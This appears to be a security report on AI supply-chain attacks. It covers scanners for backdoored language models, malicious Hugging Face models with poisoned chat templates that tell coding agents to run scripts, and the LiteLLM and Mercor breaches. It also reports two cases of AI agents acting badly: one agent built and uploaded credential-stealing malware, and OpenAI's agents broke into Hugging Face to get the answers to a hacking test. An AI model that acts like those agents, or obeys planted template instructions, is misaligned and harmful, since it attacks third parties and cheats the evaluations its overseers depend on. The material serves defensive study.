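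The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Much of the resulting text resembles the examples that taught the model the backdoor, often including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that keep recurring and tests each as a possible trigger. It looks for three effects:

- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
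- Its output becomes less varied.
- Its output differs sharply from its normal answer to the same prompt.

The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on a set of ordinary prompts and flags the model if any candidate changes its behaviour enough. An approximate trigger often works. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed sentence, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

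They also tested two scanners from 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, while ICLScan checks how readily a model accepts a new, dummy backdoor written into its prompt. The table shows what share of the models with the fixed-sentence backdoor each scanner detected.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
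| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both older scanners did worse than their developers had claimed, even though ICLScan was given the bad behaviour to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing competitors to their own scanner, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The BAIT percentages are also best treated as approximate, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or twelve.

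The test included only backdoors added by fine-tuning. A model that saw 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions during pretraining might not repeat them as readily. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and is no "silver bullet". An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would make approximate triggers less useful.

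Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and tried to work out what circumstances would trigger it, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close in meaning to the trigger of a backdoored Llama 2 model. None of them activated the backdoor, so they would give an investigator a lead but not proof.

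Other researchers examine the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two small models. When Khilar trained models to evade the method, traces of the trigger remained but no longer ranked first overall. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labelled clean models "suspicious" in a trial with three backdoored models and five clean ones. The paper acknowledges that eight models are too few to establish an error rate.

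A developer can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple probes of a model's internal activity detected that it was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen normal one. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, but the threat analysis reports that some probes worked without examples of the trigger. But a probe has nothing to detect until somebody sends the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking it before release.

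### Removing a backdoor

In 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Hubinger trained "sleeper agents", models with hidden backdoors, and showed that the backdoors could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Training the models on deliberately difficult prompts even made the backdoors harder to detect. The researchers inserted the backdoors through fine-tuning, so the result did not show whether backdoors from poisoned web data would last as long.

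Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. When they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero, but in Pythia's pretraining the decline was slow. Clean training also made the Pythia backdoor more precise, because phrases that merely resembled the trigger soon stopped activating it. A developer who continues training might therefore remove the approximate triggers that help a scanner find the backdoor while the backdoor itself still works.

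Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked faster. To counter the language-switching backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and somewhat longer training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. The advantage of targeted training might help explain why Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors for producing gibberish survived later training, while those for answering harmful requests mostly did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but developers rarely have any reason to train them not to produce gibberish.

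More specialised methods don't require the developer to know the trigger. The threat analysis cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and then trains the model to resist it. It improved backdoor removal in the models tested. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the developer can use to repair the model.

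A developer who already knows the trigger may be able to disable the mechanism behind it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model switch languages, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. It found internal features that distinguished prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detects the trigger does not necessarily stop the behaviour. Switching off other features that carried the signal forward could suppress the change of language.

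## Malicious models on Hugging Face

A downloaded model can harm its user even without a backdoor in its weights, because the files that come with the weights may contain ordinary malware. Most malicious models that security companies have reported on Hugging Face work this way. An attacker uploads a model under an appealing name and waits for a person or an automated system to open it on a computer that holds passwords or keys.

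### How opening a model can run a program

Some model files contain instructions as well as data. For years, the usual format was pickle, which Python, the main programming language in machine learning, uses to save objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object. Those steps can call other functions on the computer, including ones that delete files or connect to a stranger's server. They run when the file is loaded, before the user has given the model any input.

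Some models also come with their own Python files, usually because their structure is too new for the standard loading software. To use such a model, the user switches on an option that lets the software run those files. This amounts to running a stranger's program, even though the option looks like a routine setting. Datasets can cause the same problem. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face itself began with a malicious dataset, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

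The GGUF format, popular with people who run models on their own computers, carries a less direct risk. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* explains that GGUF models are often compressed to between a quarter and half their original size, and that one file contains everything needed to run them. That includes the chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the layout the model expects. The software applies the template to every message, and users rarely look at it. Anyone who edits it can add hidden instructions for the model. These usually do harm only if a person acts on the model's answer or the model is an agent that can run commands.

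Pillar Security reported the problem of poisoned templates in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Both said they did not consider it a direct vulnerability and left users to vet their own models, according to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*. They were right in the narrow sense that a poisoned template uses the format as its designers intended. Seventeen months later, a researcher found attackers using such templates on Hugging Face.

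### What safetensors prevents

The safetensors format stores a model's weights and a short description of their layout, but no instructions, so loading a safetensors file can't run a program the way loading a pickle can. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* recommends the format as "a robust way to verify the embedded code". That wording is slightly misleading, because safetensors files are safer by having no code to verify.

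This protection covers only the weights file, and the format does not check what the weights make the model do. An attacker can instead alter the template, the configuration or any custom code, which are in other files in the same repository. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that analysts at Spectrum Security make this point about templates.

Converting old models to safetensors has also created a risk. Hugging Face offers a bot that converts models and proposes the new file to the model's owner. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how HiddenLayer, an AI security company, built a malicious model that let it impersonate the bot. An attacker who did this could have replaced the models of users who trusted the bot's proposals.

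### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, HiddenLayer found malicious code in a copy that another account had uploaded. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

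The script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore switch malware without changing anything on Hugging Face. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, it failed without an error message. The attack did not use the weights, so storing them as safetensors would not have prevented it.

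In under 18 hours, the copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the copy, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns, such as a first name and surname with three digits. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, but only indirect evidence about the downloads. Nobody has published a count of infected computers. The number must be lower than that of genuine downloads, because a victim needed Windows and had to run the script.

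HiddenLayer also found six repositories with almost the same malicious script. Another account had uploaded them on 24 April under names that resembled those of well-known models, so the campaign had been running for about two weeks. It used some of the same servers as an earlier campaign on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. The Hacker News links the malware in that earlier campaign to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, but HiddenLayer says only that the two campaigns are "possibly linked".

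### Models published by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new account published what appeared to be a version of Meta's Llama model. JFrog, a software security company, found that the files contained a credential-stealing program instead of model weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the fake model.

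The evidence came from a mistake by the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malicious program ran on the agent's own machine and posted what it found there to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key, a database password and the agent's task list. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

The fake Llama combined custom code, two malicious pickle files and a chat template designed to break out of the software that processes it. Current versions of PyTorch, which many developers use to build and load models, block the pickles by default. Hugging Face's loading software blocks the template, but some servers process templates without that protection. The custom code would have run for anyone who had switched on the option to allow it.

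Five hours later, the same account, now renamed, published a second malicious model that had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, presumably because its scanners had no weights file to inspect. This model looked for settings that seemed to belong to one model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a specific victim in mind.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Two were the malicious models, nine were tests, and two were for receiving stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the programs had reached a real victim.

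### Five repositories in 3.27 million

Two days after those uploads, the security research group malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). 黃 reports that downloads had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed the models on 29 November.

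Two of the five came from a single account, which advertised them as "uncensored", meaning that they would not refuse requests. The uploader had attached a Windows program to the end of each GGUF file, after the weights, where the software that runs models does not read it. The chat templates were harmless until 26 November, when the uploader changed them so that the model would begin every answer with a command. A user who pasted that command into a Windows terminal would start the hidden program, which stole passwords, recorded keystrokes and webcam images, and mined cryptocurrency.

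The other three repositories held identical copies of a small model from the Qwen family. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false instruction telling coding agents to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the malware that the script was meant to deliver.

Opening one of these models was not enough to cause an infection. The user also had to run the command or have given an agent permission to run commands. Anyone who downloaded the first two models before 26 November got the hidden program without the instruction that would start it. Malspark's headline nevertheless referred to more than 2,400 "victims", counting every download as an infection.

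Five out of 3,273,389 repositories is about 0.00015%, or one in 655,000. The true rate is probably higher. Malspark looked for bad templates and for programs attached to GGUF files, and it found templates to examine in only 572,184 repositories. Measured against those, the rate is one in 114,000. A repository without a template could still contain a malicious pickle or malicious custom code. The scan also covered a single day, so it missed repositories that Hugging Face had already removed, including the fake Privacy Filter and the AI agent's 13 repositories. A scan one day earlier would have found nothing wrong with the templates of the two "uncensored" models.

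Other counts are much higher. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* (Verma and Patel) cites a JFrog count of 400 models with malicious code among more than a million. Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). The shares in the table are calculated from these figures.

| Count | Models covered | Models flagged | Share |
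|---|---|---|---|
| malspark, November 2026 | 3,273,389 | 5 | 0.00015% |
| JFrog, cited by Verma and Patel | over 1 million | 400 | up to 0.04% |
| Protect AI, reported by The Next Web | over 4 million | 51,700 | up to 1.3% |

The three companies counted different things. A suspicious file may be the work of a careless developer, so Protect AI's figure is a poor measure of how many people are trying to attack users. None of the figures measures a user's chance of infection either, because that depends on which models the user downloads. Someone who gets a well-known model from its developer's account is probably safer than someone looking for an unofficial "uncensored" version.

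### Taking over an abandoned name

Programs usually fetch a model by its account name and model name. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed that a stranger can take over both names after an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account. The account name becomes available again, so the stranger can register it and upload a new model under the old model's name. Programs that still request the old model will then get the new one. Expired domains create the same weakness in image datasets.

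If an owner deletes a model, programs that depend on it stop working, and somebody will probably investigate. The takeover is harder to notice if the owner transferred the model first. Suppose one company buys another, moves its models to a new account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so everything keeps working and nobody has a reason to update the code. But if a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops, and programs start receiving the stranger's model without any interruption.

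Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service, it found models whose original accounts no longer existed. For each service, it registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing a program that let it issue commands remotely on the machine once the service ran the model. Google's service ran the model in an isolated environment with limited access. On Microsoft's service, Unit 42 also obtained the machine's permissions, which would have given an attacker initial access to a customer's account.

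Thousands of open-source projects also referred to model names that anyone could register. Some used one of these names as the default setting, so a user might never have chosen the model.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now checks every day for models whose owners have disappeared and stops customers from deploying them. Such a model could still be deployable for several hours before the next check, and the checks don't protect projects that fetch models directly from Hugging Face.

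### When the weights are the problem

In all the cases so far, the malicious instructions were in a file that an expert could read. If someone has trained the model to misbehave, the files may all be valid, leaving nothing for a file scanner to find. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions PoisonGPT, an early demonstration in which researchers uploaded a model that inserted falsehoods but looked just like the real one.

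In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep, showed how cheaply an open-weight model can now be poisoned. As a harmless first test, she fine-tuned a model to change the way it wrote names in JavaScript, according to her social media post quoted in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. The model did so even when she explicitly told it to use the usual style. She then made it write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. This took ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

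Ten examples is far fewer than the 250 documents that worked in pretraining, but Paxton-Fear was altering a finished model and controlled all the data. Souly and colleagues needed more than ten even in fine-tuning, so her figure may not hold for every model. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to poison. Her model apparently wrote vulnerable code consistently, so a company that checks its code would have a reasonable chance of noticing. A model that wrote vulnerable code only after a trigger would be harder to catch.

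An attacker may not need to train a model to tamper with it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes how the researchers made an AI agent run an attacker's command by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, small components that had rarely been active. The edited agent behaved normally in standard safety tests. The technique requires access to the model's stored weights, which an intruder in a company's storage system would have. Microsoft has not seen criminals use it.

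Advanced AI agents could spot these edits when the researchers asked them to inspect the weights, but the agents needed the original model for comparison to do so reliably. The Microsoft edits made large changes in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model. Such a comparison would therefore probably not expose a model like Paxton-Fear's, which she altered by fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for backdoors by running the model, but it also misses some.

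### Scanning, pinning and signing

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, and its pickle scanner checks them against a list of dangerous functions. The security company ReversingLabs says researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found dangerous functions missing from the list. ReversingLabs itself found two malicious models with deliberately broken pickle files. The malicious code came before the break, so it still ran, but the scanner reported an error without flagging the files as dangerous.

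Those two models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, judging by Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). They may have been a test of a new method, and Hugging Face improved the scanner after removing them. But in March 2026, a fake Qwen2 model stayed on the site for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner had either found "no issue" or not yet examined it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). Scanning is an easy way to catch known attacks, but a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

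Pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of the latest. A user who had pinned one of the "uncensored" models before 26 November would have avoided the poisoned template, although the hidden program would still have been in the file. Pinning should also protect against name reuse, because the new owner's repository won't contain the requested version and the download will fail. Unit 42 recommends pinning, as well as checking important models and then keeping private copies of them. But pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious. A user who pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same script every time.

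The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a standard for signing models. The developer signs a list of hashes of the model's files, so one signature protects them all. Unlike a hub's own records, the signature remains useful if an intruder takes over the developer's Hugging Face account, unless the intruder also has the signing key. It would also protect against name reuse if the downloader's software required the original developer's signature.

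However, a malicious model can carry a valid signature, because a signature only proves who issued the model. The person who uploaded the "uncensored" models could have validly signed them, as could Paxton-Fear with her backdoored model. A signature from OpenAI could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, but only to users who knew to look for one, and people who run a script on the instructions of a stranger's page are unlikely to check.

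None of these checks can establish that a model is safe, so Microsoft also recommends limiting what the model can do. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, run its code in an isolated environment with restricted internet access, and ask a person before it takes a risky action. These limits would have made it much harder for the AI agent's models to steal anything. They offer less protection against a model that writes subtly flawed code, because the developer who asked for the code will eventually run it outside that environment.

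## The LiteLLM compromise and the Mercor breach

Even developers who never download a stranger's model install software written by people they don't know. LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets an application use models from many companies through one interface. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026. The March attack reached Mercor, which supplies human-made training data to leading AI developers.

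### Why attackers wanted LiteLLM

An application normally needs a separate key for each AI service it uses, and LiteLLM needs all of those keys to pass requests on. Many companies also run it as a gateway, a central server that connects their staff and programs to every model the company pays for. Researchers at Sonatype, a software security company, point out in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* that an attacker who compromises a package like LiteLLM can steal these keys without breaking into any AI service. The same machines often also hold passwords for databases and cloud storage.

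LiteLLM is installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the Python Package Index. PyPI is the public site where most Python programmers get their packages. Some users don't know they have LiteLLM, because another package installed it. Daniel Hnyk counted 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them set no version limits that would have kept out the malicious releases (Willison, *LiteLLM Hack*, 2026).

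### From a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, a scanner from the company Aqua that programmers use to check their software for known security flaws. On 1 March, Aqua disclosed that attackers had already broken into its systems once. It then replaced its credentials over several days, without cancelling all the old ones at once.

This matters because one credential often gives access to others. If a company changes its passwords on Monday but doesn't cancel a stolen key to its password store until Thursday, the thief can read the new passwords on Tuesday. Aqua says the attacker could have stolen its new credentials this way, but it confirms only that its cleanup was incomplete.

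On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on a ready-made Trivy step that developers add to their automated builds, so developers who specified an older version by its label could still get the malicious code.

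LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three weaknesses that let the attackers go further. The build system did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept long-lived publishing credentials there, including the one for PyPI. Trivy could therefore read the credentials for releasing LiteLLM as well as the code it was checking.

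At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon after. They did not change the public source code on GitHub, so reading it would not have revealed the malware. The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's code. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program did not use LiteLLM.

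A bug in the malware exposed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that the malware kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, was the first to report the malware, after it crashed his machine. Without the bug, it might have stayed online for longer.

LiteLLM was one target in a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to packages on npm, tools from the security company Checkmarx, LiteLLM, and, on 27 March, Telnyx, another Python package. Each theft could enable the next, because malware on a programmer's machine may find the credentials for publishing that programmer's packages. PyPI expects such attacks to continue for as long as they keep producing new credentials.

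### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI, which removed them, says 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine. Hnyk used PyPI's public data to count 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, but PyPI reports more than 119,000.

PyPI's figures make a period of 152 minutes more plausible than one of 40. At PyPI's estimate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have been installed roughly 258,000 times in 152 minutes. The 119,000 malicious downloads would be 46% of that total, which agrees with PyPI's statement that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was latest. In 40 minutes, there would have been only about 68,000 installations of any version, fewer than the malicious downloads alone. According to LiteLLM's own notice, anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00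 UTC may be affected.

Downloads are a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated build systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day and some hold no useful secrets. A 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack is better evidence of theft. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed the archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). But a company's domain in the archive does not prove that anyone went on to break into that company.

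OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines, more than three times the number of downloads. Pipelines sharing stored copies could explain the difference, but the OECD summary is AI-generated and does not explain the figure.

### What happened at Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists to write and grade training material. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the end of March, Mercor told TechCrunch that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. It said it had acted quickly to contain the incident and brought in outside investigators, but it would not say whether anyone had taken customers' or contractors' data.

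Lapsus$, an extortion group, offered what it said was Mercor's data and claimed to have about four terabytes, including source code, a database and a large collection of video. TechCrunch saw a sample that appeared to contain internal messages, support tickets and recordings of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The sample suggests that the group had some real data, but it doesn't confirm the full amount. TechCrunch could not establish how Lapsus$ had obtained data from an attack attributed to TeamPCP. One group may have passed credentials or data to the other.

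Wired reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said that its users' data was not affected. Contractors on the paused projects lost work.

The breach was potentially serious for developers because they have to give their suppliers detailed information about what they want their models to learn. For example, a developer that wants its next model to be better at tax law has to provide sample problems, instructions for the people who write the answers, and a scoring guide that lists what a strong answer contains and which mistakes should be penalized most. A competitor with these documents would learn which skills the developer is working on and how it measures them. If the competitor also had the finished answers and scores, it could train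 its own model on material that the developer had paid for.

None of this would give the competitor the weights. The damage is hard to assess from outside, because some projects will be routine and others will reveal plans for an unreleased model. But a single breach of a supplier with several large customers can expose the secrets of all of them, and a developer cannot prevent that by tightening security on its own servers. It also cannot revoke a leaked scoring guide as it could a leaked key.

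An intruder who could change the supplier's files might do more harm by poisoning them than by stealing them. A few dozen bad examples can be enough to corrupt a model during fine-tuning, and a developer would probably trust ratings from its usual supplier more than a page from the open web. However, Lapsus$ claimed only to have copied Mercor's data.

The Mercor case is borderline under this report's test for a major breach. Mercor confirmed an incident, and the group's sample suggests that outsiders' information was exposed. But most of the evidence that training data was stolen comes from the thieves.

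### Other attacks on AI packages

Attackers had targeted AI developers' packages before. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI with the same name as a component of PyTorch. The attacker did not need any of PyTorch's passwords, because the installer for PyTorch's nightly version, an unfinished build for testing, fetched the copy on PyPI instead of the one on PyTorch's own server. For about five days, people who used this installer on Linux got a program that stole files from their machines.

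In December 2024, attackers published two malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular package for recognising objects in images. The malicious versions used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*. The founder of the company behind the package announced a clean version, but users soon reported two more malicious ones. The first cleanup had evidently not shut the attackers out, and something similar happened at Aqua 15 months later.

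Shai-Hulud, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that first appeared on npm in September 2025, automated the theft of publishing credentials. It searched a programmer's machine for account tokens, added itself to that programmer's packages and published them. A second wave in November exposed about 400,000 apparent secrets, as IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* (2025) reports. A scanning tool could confirm only about 10,000 of them as valid, but more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked on 1 December, about a week later. An attacker could have used any that still worked to publish more packages.

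A version called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised the official Python package for Mistral AI's models. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security found malicious versions of that package, one other PyPI package and over 170 npm packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the attack. The malware ran when a program loaded the Mistral package, so it threatened Mistral's customers, but it is not evidence that anyone reached Mistral's weights. LiteLLM said it was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service without using the package.

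Another variant, Hades, infected bioinformatics tools and used new packages with names that would appeal to AI programmers. SC Media reports that the malware began with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons. The request was apparently meant to make an AI system refuse to analyse the file. It would not fool ordinary scanners, but it might fool a company that relied on a language model to check its packages. By then, attacks related to Mini Shai-Hulud had affected 473 package files since 1 June.

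### Fixed versions and waiting periods

Pinning protected some LiteLLM users in March. LiteLLM also distributes its gateway as a Docker image, a ready-to-run bundle of a program and the software it needs. The official image used fixed versions of its dependencies and did not install the malicious packages, so its users were safe. Anyone who had pinned version 1.82.6 or earlier was also safe.

Pinning a package to a version number doesn't fully protect a user, because someone with a stolen publishing credential might add a new file to that release, which the user could then receive. PyPI restricted the adding of files to old releases in July 2026. This closes a gap but would not have stopped the LiteLLM attacks, because the attackers published new versions both times. PyPI also recommends lock files, which record each package's hash as well as its version, so that the installer rejects any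 file that doesn't match a recorded hash.

PyPI suggests that users wait before installing new releases. Three days would have been more than enough to avoid both of LiteLLM's malicious releases. But a delay also holds back urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception for them, and it only helps if someone finds the malware in the meantime. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from worried users. If everyone had waited, it would have had to rely much more on security companies that scan new packages.

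### The second LiteLLM attack

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after the March attack. LiteLLM says it moved security scans and tests into isolated environments and the release process into a separate repository, so that a malicious scanner would no longer have access to publishing credentials. It also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI recognises a project's approved release process and gives it a short-lived token, so there is no permanent key to steal. Either change would probably have blocked the attackers' route.

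In October, attackers took over the release process itself. A LiteLLM employee had put the master key for an experimental internal service in a public repository on 27 May. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). On 10 October, an attacker used that key to enter the service and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's account. The token gave access to every repository, including the separate one for releases, and helped the attacker get two engineers' tokens.

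Until that week, only an account tied to one laptop in LiteLLM's office could publish a release. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company had temporarily allowed any two engineers to publish one together, so that it could send customers daily fixes. The attacker met the two-person requirement alone, using one stolen token to start the release on 21 October and another to approve it.

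| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 h 32 min (PyPI) or about 40 min (LiteLLM) | 1 h 44 min |
| Downloads from PyPI | over 119,000 | about 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | unaffected | affected |
| How the attackers published | stolen PyPI credential | LiteLLM's own release system |

This time the attacker's release replaced the Docker images labelled "latest" and "main-stable", but users who had pinned an earlier version were still safe. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials to see which AI models they could run.

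Signatures did not help, because LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system built and signed the malicious release. Checking the release's provenance might have helped. The attacker had pointed the release process at a copy of the code in an account called Berri-AI instead of the real BerriAI, and the build records for the Docker image listed the false name. A program that accepted only images built from the real repository could have rejected the image. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing its releases with a stored key. That leaves one less secret to steal, but an attacker who controls the release system can still have it sign whatever it builds.

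## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The LiteLLM attackers changed one package that many companies install. Someone who could change files on Hugging Face might reach far more people, because the site offers more than three million public models. In July 2026, an intruder got into some of the production systems that run the live site. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users run on the site), but how reassuring this is depends on what the company could check.

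### From an uploaded dataset to internal clusters

When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open it to prepare it for display and search. In July 2026, a malicious dataset attacked the servers that opened it, whereas malicious models usually harm the people who download them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), two flaws in the processing software let the dataset run code on a worker, one of the machines that do this job. The intruder then gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and used them to get into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together).

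A machine that opens strangers' files is one of the most likely on the site to run hostile code, so ideally it would hold no credentials that work elsewhere. Hugging Face has since fixed both flaws and tightened the rules on what can run on its clusters.

According to OpenAI (2026), the intruders were a group of its own AI agents, which broke in to find the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts their recorded activity at about four and a half days, only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems.

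| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | First recorded action, outside Hugging Face |
| 11 July (Saturday) | The intruder enters Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
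| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |

When Hugging Face made its announcement, it knew that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose it was. It suggested that the agent might be running on a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or on an unrestricted open-weight one. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, unaware that its own agents were responsible.

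James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, counts from the weekend of the attack. By OpenAI's dates, the delay was nine days. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, so the delay is better evidence of weak monitoring than of the secrecy the headline could suggest.

### What the intruder reached

On 16 July, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. According to the summary of its later technical account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the intruder had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test, and had read some operational records of searches.

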